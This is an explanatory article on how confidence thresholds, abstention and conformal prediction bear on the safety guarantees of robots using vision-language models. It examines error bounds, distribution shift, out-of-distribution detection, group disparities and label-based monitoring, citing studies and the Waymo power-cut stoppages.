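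An image filter can send doubtful cases to a person. In doubtful cases, a training program can simply withhold the reward, because the agent will usually get another chance to earn it.

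## Can a robot that acts only on confident perceptions be guaranteed safe?

A robot that acts only on confident perceptions can be guaranteed to obey a written rule, but only with some minimum probability. For the road-crossing controller of Yang and colleagues, that minimum is 88% if a run depends on five perceptions and 8% if it depends on 100. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this decline, but often leaves the robot with several possible actions to choose from. Waiting also counts as harmless under the guarantee, though it isn't always.

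### A controller with three truth values

Yang and colleagues first ask GPT-4 how to cross a road at a traffic light. It lists three steps: approach the crossing, wait for the light to turn green, and cross. GPT-4 then states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Crossing, for example, requires the robot to be at the crossing and the light to be green.

A program turns these answers into a finite state machine, which is a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition and an action, and the robot follows an arrow when its condition is true. To let the robot abstain, Yang and colleagues add a third truth value, "uncertain", and give every state an arrow that leads back to itself with no action. After following this arrow, the robot looks at the next image.

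The scores come from Grounded-SAM, a detector that searches an image for objects named in text. To choose the thresholds, Yang and colleagues ran it on driving images from the Argoverse dataset and compared its results with the labels. With an accept threshold of 0.45 and a reject threshold of 0.2, 98.3% of accepted propositions were true and 97.5% of rejected propositions were false.

In the road-crossing demonstration, the model gave a red light a score of 0.4 for green, so the robot waited and crossed only after a later image. If the score had been 0.46, the robot would have crossed on red.

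### What the two theorems guarantee

Before the robot moves, a program called a model checker tests the controller against a rule, in this case "never cross when the light is not green". It checks every combination of controller state and road state. The controller passes under the single assumption that every perception not marked uncertain is correct. The two theorems give a probability that this assumption holds.

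Let *p_t* be the accuracy of accepted propositions and *p_f* the accuracy of rejected ones. The first theorem states that a perception not marked uncertain is correct with probability at least min(*p_t*, *p_f*), which is 0.975 here. The second extends this to a run with at most *N* such perceptions:

$$\Pr(\text{the run obeys the rule})\ge \min(p_t,p_f)^N$$

The demonstration used five perceptions, which gives 0.975⁵ = 0.88. In a second demonstration, a robot arm removed red blocks from a table using three perceptions, which gives 0.975³ = 0.93.

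The first theorem limits the error rate across a mixture of propositions, so the limit may not hold for each proposition separately. The accuracies here cover crosswalks, traffic lights and cars together. If a tenth of the accepted propositions were about traffic lights and all the errors were among them, 17% of the accepted traffic-light propositions would be false.

The accuracies are also estimates, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many detections these estimates are based on. If 0.975 came from five errors in 200 rejections, the true error rate could be as high as 5.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the guarantee for five perceptions would fall from 0.88 to 0.77.

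The second theorem multiplies probabilities, which is justified if errors are independent. A bound that doesn't need independence adds up the chances of error instead:

$$\Pr(\text{no errors in } N \text{ perceptions})\ge 1-N(1-p)$$

This is called the union bound. The table compares the two for *p* = 0.975 and also gives the accuracy that the product formula would require for a 99% guarantee.

| Perceptions in the run | Product | Union bound | Accuracy needed for 99% |
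|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.9995 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| 100 | 0.08 | None | 0.9999 |

Dropping the independence assumption barely weakens the bound for short runs, but for long runs both bounds are too weak to be useful. To certify an accuracy of 0.9999 with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 30,000 accepted test cases without an error, and as many rejected ones.

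Errors probably cluster. If the detector misread 2.5% of traffic lights every time and never misread the others, a robot at a randomly chosen light would have a 97.5% chance of making no errors, however many images it took. That is much better than the chance found by multiplying the per-image success rates, but a robot stationed at one of the misread lights would fail every day.

The number of perceptions, *N*, can also grow quickly because it includes rejections. A robot that takes one image per second at a red light, and correctly rejects "green" each time, makes 60 perceptions in a minute. The product for those 60 alone is 0.22.

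This figure is low partly because the theorem's assumption fails even when an error is harmless, as when the robot wrongly rejects a green light and only has to wait. A bound that counted only errors leading to a violation would be higher, so the low figure doesn't mean that the robot will probably break the rule.

The guarantee also applies only to the model of the road, which records whether the robot is at the crossing, whether the light is green and whether the robot has reached the other side. The model doesn't include cars, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

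### When waiting is itself unsafe

A robot that never moves satisfies the rule against crossing on red, but stopping in some places creates a danger that the rule doesn't cover. If a robot checked the light again halfway across and got an uncertain result, stopping would leave it standing in traffic.

The penalty for waiting therefore depends on where the robot is. With the penalties used earlier for wrong decisions, the robot should never wait if the penalty for waiting is more than about 9.1. That penalty may be 1 at the kerb, but it could easily exceed 9.1 in the middle of the road. A controller could have a different fallback for each state, such as finishing the crossing or returning to the kerb.

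Waiting can cause problems when many vehicles do it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

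Waymo doesn't attribute its cars' stoppages during a power cut to a vision-language score, but the cars had a similar fallback of stopping and requesting help when uncertain. That works if such cases are rare and unrelated, but a power cut makes every car uncertain about the same thing at the same time. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars during an earthquake, flood or fire.

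Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then announced an update for the whole fleet. According to Smart Cities Dive, the update was meant to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". In threshold terms, Waymo chose to make the cars abstain less often at these intersections.

### Separate scores for perception and plan

A robot can also perceive a scene correctly but choose a bad plan. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores perception and planning separately. Its system uses LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP image encoder, to write a driving plan from a camera image and a task such as "turn left at the traffic light".

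The perception score must reach 0.7 before the model writes a plan. If it is lower, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly, then looks again until the score is high enough. The plan then gets its own score, and the robot carries it out only if that score is also at least 0.7.

To calibrate the perception score, Bhatt and colleagues had CLIP classify 3,000 objects in 542 images from Carla, a driving simulator. In a new image, the program takes the second-highest confidence, *r*, and in essence calculates

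$$u_p=\frac{\text{calibration objects whose true label scored above } r}{\text{all calibration objects}}$$

The paper uses conformal prediction to interpret this as a lower bound on the probability that the top label is correct. But conformal prediction guarantees an error rate chosen before anyone sees the new image, and here the error rate depends on the image through *r*. An invented example with two possible labels shows the problem.

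| Kind of image | Share of images | Top confidence | Second confidence | Top label correct | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Always | 1.00 |
| Glare | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Never | 0.90 |

Images with glare get a perception score of 0.90 although the model always misreads them. If an engineer had decided in advance to keep every label with a confidence above 0.2, the correct label would be kept in 90% of all images. That rate is true of the collection as a whole, but the images with glare are the 10% in which the correct label is dropped.

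A weaker guarantee does hold for a single look. With the pass mark fixed at 0.7 in advance, at most about 30% of all images can both pass and be misread. The error rate among the images that pass can be higher. If only half of all images passed, up to 60% of those could be wrong.

To compute the plan score, the program prompts the model to judge whether its plan obeys ten driving rules and records the probability of "yes". The rules include waiting for pedestrians, not turning left on red, and not waiting forever. To calibrate this score, Bhatt and colleagues generated plans for 400 simulated images and ran a model checker on the plans. Running the model checker on every new plan while driving could take too long.

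The calibration formula keeps only plans that passed the check, so the share of plans that failed has no effect on the score. It also counts a plan as passing if it satisfies at least one rule, although the stated aim is to satisfy all ten. The score can still rank plans usefully, but a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that a plan has a 70% chance of obeying the rules.

### What 50 driving scenes can show

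Bhatt and colleagues tested the system on 50 real driving scenes. Four of the 50 plans broke a rule, and all four had plan scores below 0.7. Withholding low-scoring plans therefore reduced violations from 8% to zero.

The paper doesn't report how many good plans the system withheld, but the average plan score of 0.955 gives a rough limit. If that average covers the same 50 scenes, the scores fell short of 1 by a total of 2.25. Each withheld plan adds more than 0.3 to that total, so there were at most seven. Four of them were bad, so on this evidence the plan threshold withheld at most three good plans, a small loss of coverage.

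If the robot carried out between 43 and 46 plans in the test without a violation, the true violation rate among such plans could still be as high as 6% to 7%, at 95% confidence. The threshold caught all four bad plans, but this is weak evidence that it catches nearly all bad plans. A threshold that catches only 47% of bad plans would catch all four about one time in 20.

Most of the improvement came before Bhatt and colleagues applied the plan threshold. They had first fine-tuned the model on plans that passed the model checker, using 800 simulated images. This raised the average probability of satisfying the rules from 0.316 to 0.959.

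Looking again raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936. The robot discards images with low scores, which would raise the average even if accuracy stayed the same, so the increase alone isn't evidence of better perception. A separate simulator test measured accuracy, with the same threshold for both scores.

| Threshold | Objects classified correctly | Extra looks on average | Probability of satisfying the rules |
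|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 0.3 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 84.2% | 1.2 | 95.9% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 3.6 | 98.1% |

Stricter thresholds gave higher accuracy in this test and required more looks. But the sample may have been tiny, since the three accuracies equal 12, 16 and 18 out of 19, and the unrounded numbers of extra looks match whole numbers divided by 17.

### Looking again until the score passes

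Looking again gives the robot new information, but it also gives a wrong perception another chance to pass. Suppose a robot waits at a light that stays red, and each image has an independent 2.5% chance of passing as green. The robot keeps looking until one does. After *k* looks, the chance of a false pass is

$$1-(1-0.025)^k$$

Now suppose a green light has a 60% chance of passing on each look, and half the lights are green. The table shows what happens if the robot gives up after a set number of looks.

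| Looks allowed | Red light passes as green | Green light passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 60% | 96% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 84% | 94% |
| 5 | 12% | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | 22% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 20 | 40% | Over 99.9% | 72% |

After five looks, the robot recognises almost every green light, so further looks mostly add false passes. The road-crossing controller has the same weakness because it keeps taking images until one triggers a crossing.

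In Bhatt and colleagues' system, the robot also stops looking when a correct label passes the confidence threshold, so the chance of a mistake grows more slowly with repeated looks. In a difficult scene, the correct label might pass on 5% of looks and a wrong one on 2.5%. The chance of a mistake would then be 2.5% with one look, 18% with ten and 33% with unlimited looks.

A real robot's repeated looks are not independent. If glare causes the mistake, ten photographs from the same position may all contain the glare, and the chance of a false pass would rise less than in the table. The extra photographs would also help less in recognising a green light. Moving the camera between photographs provides more new information but also creates more chances for error.

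Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for scores that keep the best result from several views. At a fixed threshold, each additional view can add false acceptances but never remove them. Recalibrating on the final scores corrects for this. For one set of claims about objects, with a permitted error rate of 10%, recalibration raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49.

The robot can still stop early when it is confident, as long as an engineer fixes the stopping rule before calibration. *SafeVantage* (2026) describes a robot with a simpler limit, a fixed budget of actions and travel distance. The robot searches for an object within that budget, then answers "yes", "no" or "abstain".

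### Calibrating on whole runs

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced a way to get a guarantee for a whole run without multiplying the accuracies of its steps, for robots that plan with a language model. They point out that ordinary conformal prediction fails over several steps because each step depends on the last and the robot's actions change what it sees next, so they treat each run as one calibration example.

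The calculation is short:

1. Record complete runs and label the correct action at every step.
2. For each run, keep only the lowest score that the model gave to a correct action.
3. Set the threshold so that the required share of these lowest scores lies above it.
4. In a new run, keep every action that scores at least as high as the threshold.

With 99 recorded runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 99 numbers. A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of keeping the correct action at every step. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the calculation compares whole runs.

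The robot may keep other actions along with the correct one. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly.

*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to decide when a robot has looked enough. The robot explores a building to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. Each view can eliminate answers that score too low, and the robot stops when one answer remains. The method weights each view by the model's rating of its relevance, so a picture of the hallway does little to eliminate answers about the dishwasher.

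This avoids the problem of looking until something passes, because the threshold already allows for the lowest score that the correct answer receives during a run. However, if time runs out with several answers left, or with none, the robot guesses from its most relevant view, and the guarantee does not cover that guess.

### What whole-run guarantees cost

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, compared calibration on separate steps with calibration on whole runs, using simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. For a navigation model called DUET, the table gives the average share of steps at which the correct action remained, followed by the average number of actions left.

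| Target | Calibrated on steps | Calibrated on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4%, 2.6 actions | 96.5%, 6.7 actions |
| 80% | 72.9%, 1.4 actions | 93.6%, 6.1 actions |
| 70% | 60.8%, 1.0 action | 89.7%, 5.2 actions |

Calibration on individual steps missed every target. Dependence between steps may not be the only reason, because the calibration and test runs took place in different buildings. Calibration on whole runs met the targets but left so many possible actions that the robot could rarely act alone. One difficult step sets the score for its entire run, which lowers the threshold for easy steps as well.

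The number of remaining actions can still help a robot decide when to ask for help. Without help, DUET completed 71.2% of its runs. When it asked only if more than 15 actions remained, it asked 6.4% of the time and completed 76.9% of runs. It completed 91.1% when it asked 32.3% of the time, and 98.8% when it asked whenever more than one action remained, which was 68.7% of the time. The helper was a program that knew the correct route and never made mistakes. Its help also changed what the robot saw next, so the original guarantee doesn't apply to the assisted runs.

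*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-run calibration without a helper. Its robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed or a chair. At each step, a program proposes several directions, and GPT-5 Nano scores how promising each is. The robot ignores directions that score below the threshold and takes the best of the rest. If that leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another direction it has kept.

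Chen and colleagues set the threshold by running 500 simulated searches. They rated each path to the object by its lowest-scoring step and looked for the path with the highest rating. The resulting threshold was just 0.06 in simulation, so it removed only the least promising directions, whereas the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.7 let a robot act only on confident perceptions.

| Test | Success without calibration | Success with CPNAV |
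|---|---|---|
| Simulated homes, HM3D | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Simulated buildings, MP3D | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Two real apartments | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Each simulated test had 200 searches. The real apartments had only 24 searches per method, with 20 successes against 16. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. CPNAV helped most when time was short. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 200, it raised success in the HM3D homes from 60.3% to 73.0%.

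The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 30% in simulation and 45% on the real robot, so they guarantee success in only 70% and 55% of searches. The guarantee holds only if the object is reachable, the robot moves reliably and has enough steps to try every direction it has kept, and the test homes resemble the calibration homes. The proof also doesn't account for the model mistaking another object for the target and stopping too soon.

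A failure here means not finding the object, not causing harm. To avoid collisions, the robot uses its depth camera to find clear floor and keeps a 5 cm margin around its body. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover collision avoidance. To get a guarantee against collisions over a whole run, an engineer would have to label collisions in the calibration runs and set a threshold for them.

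## Does a threshold still hold when conditions change?

A threshold can miss its error target when conditions change, even if the model and the threshold stay the same. When a proposition becomes rarer, precision can fall from 99% to 31% although the model recognises it as well as before. Changes in the images can also cause large misses. In one test, a threshold meant to keep the correct label for 90% of images kept it for only 29% to 45% of difficult photographs. A short formula corrects for a known change in base rate, but most other changes require newly labelled images.

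### When the proposition becomes rarer or more common

Suppose a camera watches for "a pedestrian is in the crossing". At its accept threshold, recall *r* is 0.90. The false-positive rate *f* is 0.01, which means that the system accepts the proposition for 1% of images without a pedestrian. If a share *π* of all images show a pedestrian, the system correctly accepts *πr* of all images and wrongly accepts (1 − *π*)*f*. Precision is therefore

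$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 images at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Precision | Pedestrians among images not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 0.99 | 9.2% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 0.83 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.05% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. But at a base rate of 0.5%, empty crossings outnumber occupied ones by 199 to 1, so false alarms on 1% of the empty crossings outnumber correct detections of 90% of the occupied ones by more than two to one. This may be part of why the reward model with 98% precision on validation data trained agents badly.

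The last column changes in the opposite direction. A machine that drives on whenever the system doesn't accept "a pedestrian is in the crossing" becomes more dangerous when it moves from a quiet road to a busy one. Among the crossings it treats as clear, the share that contain a pedestrian rises from 0.05% to 9.2%.

An engineer who knows the new base rate *π′* can correct a calibrated score *s*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a proposition is true are the odds before anyone sees the image, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. Only the first factor has changed, so the corrected score *s′* satisfies

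$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 that was calibrated at a base rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 9:1. If the base rate falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the odds before seeing the image drop from 1:1 to 1:19. The corrected odds are then 9:19, a probability of 32%. The original score has to be at least 0.994 for the corrected score to reach 0.9.

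The correction assumes that the distribution of scores has not changed for either occupied or empty crossings. If pedestrians are rarer because it is night, the images are also darker, and the formula corrects for the rarity of pedestrians but not for any change in scores caused by the darkness.

### When the images hold less evidence

A camera may drop frames or lose part of a scene. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tests whether a confidence threshold still works in such conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 300 multiple-choice questions twice, once with 15 to 18 frames per video and once with six. It gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer, and the study tried 25 thresholds on these scores.

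With all the frames, raising the threshold steadily reduced the error rate. The table compares the two conditions, both with no threshold and with a threshold of 0.71.

| Frames per video | Error rate, no threshold | Coverage at 0.71 | Selective risk at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

With two-thirds of the frames missing, the model's accuracy fell by about four percentage points and its average confidence by about three, from 0.832 to 0.804. Confidence therefore fell roughly as much as it should have, because calibration requires it to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The small drop, and a median that stayed at 0.9, are weak support for the study's conclusion that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence.

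The threshold therefore appears to have held, although coverage fell by ten points. The evidence is limited, because the model gave only 161 answers above the threshold with six frames. A measured risk of 9.3% on that many answers is compatible with a true risk between about 5% and 15%.

Token probabilities did worse in a separate run, where the model answered with a single letter and the study took that letter's probability as the confidence. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence only fell from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and average confidence was 0.872. A threshold on this score would have accepted almost as many answers as before, with more errors among them.

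### When the images look different

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. In the earlier example with ten green lights, the score of the next green light was therefore equally likely to fall into any of the 11 intervals formed by the ten scores. If the ten photographs show clear days and the next one shows fog, the foggy one is more likely to get the lowest score, and the calculation no longer applies.

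*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* measures how well conformal thresholds for CLIP-style models work on new image collections. The researchers set the thresholds on ordinary ImageNet photographs so that the set of plausible labels would contain the correct one 90% of the time, then used the same thresholds on other collections. The table gives the share of images whose set contained the correct label, for the method that adds labels until their scores reach a required total.

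| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

This method adapts to difficult images by including more labels. CLIP's average set grew from 11.5 labels on ordinary photographs to 26.7 on sketches. A method that keeps every label above one fixed probability, which is closer to an accept threshold, did much worse, keeping the correct label for 77% to 84% of sketches and only 29% to 45% of the photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

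In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the adaptive method. With CLIP, its label sets included the correct label for 91.2% of the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, although the average set grew from 9.5 to 39.4 labels. The fixed cut-off included the correct label for 64.8%. The researchers had first trained a small classification layer on the new kind of image, which probably explains the better results. An engineer without labelled images from the new conditions can't do this.

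On sketches, some classes also did far worse than the average. For 10% to 12% of classes, the prediction set contained the correct label less than 70% of the time, and for the worst classes it never did. With 50 images per class, chance alone would almost never produce rates this low. The model recognised most of these classes poorly as sketches, but its accuracy and confidence on ordinary photographs barely predicted which classes would fail (correlations of 0.06 to 0.19).

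Several repairs raised the average without helping the worst class. The method of Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, which uses unlabelled new images, brought the overall figure for sketches back to about 90%, but the worst class stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero with separate thresholds for each class, set on photographs. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% lifted CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with an average of 453 labels in each set. Thresholds set on labelled sketches lifted the worst class to 75%. With 15 labelled sketches per class, the worst class reached about 53%.

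*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tests BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, on photographs of skin lesions. It applies conformal prediction, which uses a confidence threshold to select a set of possible diagnoses for each photograph. On the original collection, the sets contained the correct diagnosis 96% of the time overall, and the lowest rate for any single diagnosis was 60%. On a collection from another source, the lowest rate was 21%. Separate thresholds for each diagnosis raised it to 93%, but those sets ruled out very little, holding an average of 6.2 of the seven possible diagnoses on the original collection.

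An engineer who expects conditions to vary can calibrate on the hardest ones. Thresholds set on sketches kept the correct label for 93% of ordinary photographs, slightly above the target, whereas thresholds set on photographs fell below the target on sketches. The drawback is larger label sets, or more abstention, in easy conditions.

### When the cases come from one journey

Images from a single journey are not interchangeable, even if the weather never changes. A robot that takes a wrong turn at its third step sees the wrong corridor at the fourth, so one mistake affects the rest of the route. Long journeys also contribute more images to the calibration set than short ones.

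Whole journeys can be interchangeable, as long as they come from the same buildings and the same kinds of instruction. The episode-normalised method that Feliren and colleagues published in September 2026 relies on this, because it calibrates on the worst step of each journey.

The "normalised" part adjusts each score for the model's confidence at that step. If the model gives an action the probability *p*, and gives its favourite action the probability *p*_max, the score is

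$$\frac{1-p}{2-p_{\max}}$$

and the robot keeps every action whose score is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a model that gives its favourite action 0.95 keeps only actions with a probability of at least 0.37. If the favourite has just 0.40, the robot keeps every action with at least 0.04. The robot therefore has more options when the model is unsure.

Feliren and colleagues tested the guarantee by drawing calibration and test journeys at random from the same pool 300 times. On average, the share of journeys on which every correct action stayed available was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, only one of six combinations of model and dataset still reached the whole-journey target. The method accounts for dependence between steps, but it doesn't correct for differences between buildings.

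### When the object is not on the list

To catch images that no prompt describes, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) proposes a test called maximum concept matching, which needs no extra training. It takes the highest softmax score on the list,

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v(x),t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(v(x),t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

and treats the image as unlisted if *S(x)* is below a threshold. The temperature *τ* is 1 instead of CLIP's usual 0.01. At that temperature, the score mainly reflects how far the best prompt stands above the average prompt, not above its nearest rival.

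Suppose two images are each compared with 1,000 prompts, and every prompt except the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.15. If the best match has a similarity of 0.30 for the first image and 0.22 for the second, their scores are 0.00116 and 0.00107. Both scores are tiny, but a threshold between them would separate the two images.

Setting the threshold requires only images of listed objects. By convention, researchers choose the value that 95% of these images pass, then measure how many unlisted images also pass. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list, an average of 42.7% of unlisted images passed. At that rate, unlisted images would make up about 5% of those that passed if they were a tenth of all images, and 31% if they were half.

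Newer methods add prompts for things that are not on the list. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes the best-known one, NegLabel, which searches a large collection of words for those whose text vectors are least similar to the listed names and adds them to the softmax as competing labels. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) improves the choice of words. The table gives the share of images of unlisted things that passed the threshold. The last two columns come from a larger CLIP model, which may account for part of the improvement.

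| Unlisted images | Maximum concept matching | NegLabel | Debiased negative mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 30.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Scenes (Places) | 44.7% | 31.8% | 30.1% |
| Textures | 57.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Average | 42.7% | 23.8% | 21.6% |

At the same threshold, the best method lets through about one in 100 plant images and more than one in three texture images. So an engineer who doesn't know which unlisted objects will turn up can't know the error rate. The best method may also depend on the setting, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) argues that rankings of such detectors do not transfer.

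Maximum concept matching can't help a controller that has only the prompts "the traffic light is green" and "the traffic light is red". With two prompts, the score depends only on the difference between their cosine similarities to the image, so a photograph of a kitchen can score as high as one of a green light. Adding unrelated words to the list of prompts could help detect the kitchen, but this is less likely to work for an unlit traffic light, which is much closer to the original prompts. For that case, the engineer would need a prompt such as "the traffic light is off" and labelled images to test it.

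### When errors fall unevenly on groups

A threshold can meet its target overall and miss it badly for one group of images. Suppose propositions with scores above 0.9 are true 95% of the time in one group and 85% of the time in another, and the first group makes up four-fifths of the cases. The overall error rate is 7%, but the rate in the second group is 15%, three times the rate in the first. If the second group becomes more common, the overall error rate rises too.

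Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, measured the calibration of Detic, which finds objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. Both models build on CLIP. Using about 25,000 photographs of people, they compared, for each of 408 objects, photographs in which annotators had perceived a man with those in which they had perceived a woman. For many objects, the expected calibration error (ECE) differed considerably between the two groups.

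Some of these differences may be due to chance. An object needed only 50 photographs per group to be included, and there were about twice as many photographs of men as of women. Smaller samples tend to have a higher ECE even if the model is equally well calibrated. Hall and colleagues didn't measure the calibration of CLIP itself, because its scores for several objects in one picture are not probabilities. They found that CLIP recognised many objects better or worse depending on the perceived gender of the person in the picture, and that averaging over all objects largely hid this.

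Ordinary labeling choices can make a model less accurate for one group than another. For example, annotators had used the label "necktie" for swimsuits that tie at the neck as well as for conventional ties. A model that recognizes only conventional ties will do worse on photographs of women, and a single threshold can't correct for that.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, examined how a single threshold affects groups of images defined by background. They used pictures of water birds and land birds, each placed in front of water or land. The confidence score was the difference between the scores of the top two classes, and they set the threshold with a target of answering 80% of images. The error rates in the table cover only the answered images.

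| Model | Answered, all images | Answered, least-answered group | Errors, all images | Errors, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 80.3% | 67.0% | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 81.9% | 59.9% | 7.3% | 25.7% |
| SigLIP | 80.5% | 64.9% | 1.5% | 5.3% |

Even with abstention, the worst group's error rate was still about three times the average or more, partly because the score depends on the background. Sahoo and colleagues found that moving a bird between land and water backgrounds changed its score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as replacing the background with another of the same type. A bird therefore gets a larger lead in its usual surroundings than elsewhere.

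Using the best class's raw score instead of its lead over the second-best class made abstention more even across groups. The share of cases answered in the least-answered group was 4 to 6 percentage points below the average, instead of 13 to 22. But the overall error rate rose by about two points, and the worst group's error rate did not clearly improve. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the raw score increased the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. An engineer has to test both scores on the groups that matter to know which is fairer.

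### Why a temperature can transfer when a threshold does not

These failures are consistent with the finding that a fitted temperature carries over well to new classes and image styles. That finding concerns average calibration, while a threshold depends on the few cases that score above it.

Suppose a model in new conditions gives 900 answers with a confidence of 0.80, of which 82% are right, and 100 answers with a confidence of 0.99, of which 89% are right. The ECE is (0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.10) = 0.028, or 2.8%. The average after temperature scaling in the test of 35 models was 5%, so a researcher would conclude that the temperature had transferred. But a machine with an accept threshold of 0.95 would be wrong on 11% of the answers it accepted, instead of the 1% implied by their confidence.

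The transfer tests also used closed lists and averaged over many classes, so they could not reveal errors on unlisted objects or a single class that fails completely.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for a new base rate. With two prompts, dividing the raw scores by a temperature multiplies the log-odds by a constant, but a new base rate adds a constant to them. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at every temperature. If that score was calibrated at a base rate of 50% and the base rate drops to 5%, the correct value is 0.05.

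### What monitoring can detect

Some changes leave traces that a program can follow without labels, and others appear only when a person checks the images.

| Change | What to track without labels | What a person needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of images accepted | A random sample of accepted images |
| Missing or degraded evidence | Frame count, brightness and blur, because confidence may barely move | Error rate at each level of image quality |
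| Unfamiliar image style | Share of abstentions, or the size of conformal sets | Recall for each proposition separately |
| Unlisted objects | Share of images that match added, unrelated prompts best | Whether any listed prompt was true |
| Dependent cases | Number of separate journeys, not images | Whether errors cluster in a few journeys |
| Uneven groups | Share of each group answered, if the group is known | Error rate in each group |

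If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the share *q* of images accepted gives an estimate of the new base rate:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For the pedestrian camera, an accepted share of 5.45% could mean that the base rate has risen from 0.5% to (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 5%. It could also mean that the base rate is still 0.5% and fog has raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, because the system would then accept about the same share of images. Precision would be 83% in the first case and 8% in the second, and the count of accepted images isn't enough to distinguish them.

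A small labelled sample can show when a threshold no longer holds. Suppose a person checks 20 randomly chosen accepted images each day and raises an alarm after two or more errors. If precision is 99%, a false alarm occurs on about 2% of days. If precision has dropped to 83%, the check raises an alarm on 89% of days. A drop to 97% triples the error rate, but the check would raise an alarm on only 12% of days, so a system with a strict target needs larger samples or has to combine results from several weeks.

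Checking accepted images does not reveal the pedestrians that the system missed. At a base rate of 5%, only about one in 190 of the remaining images contains a pedestrian, so a random sample of 100 would contain none more often than not. The person will find missed pedestrians sooner by also checking images that scored just below the threshold, although a model that is confidently wrong in fog may give images with pedestrians very low scores.
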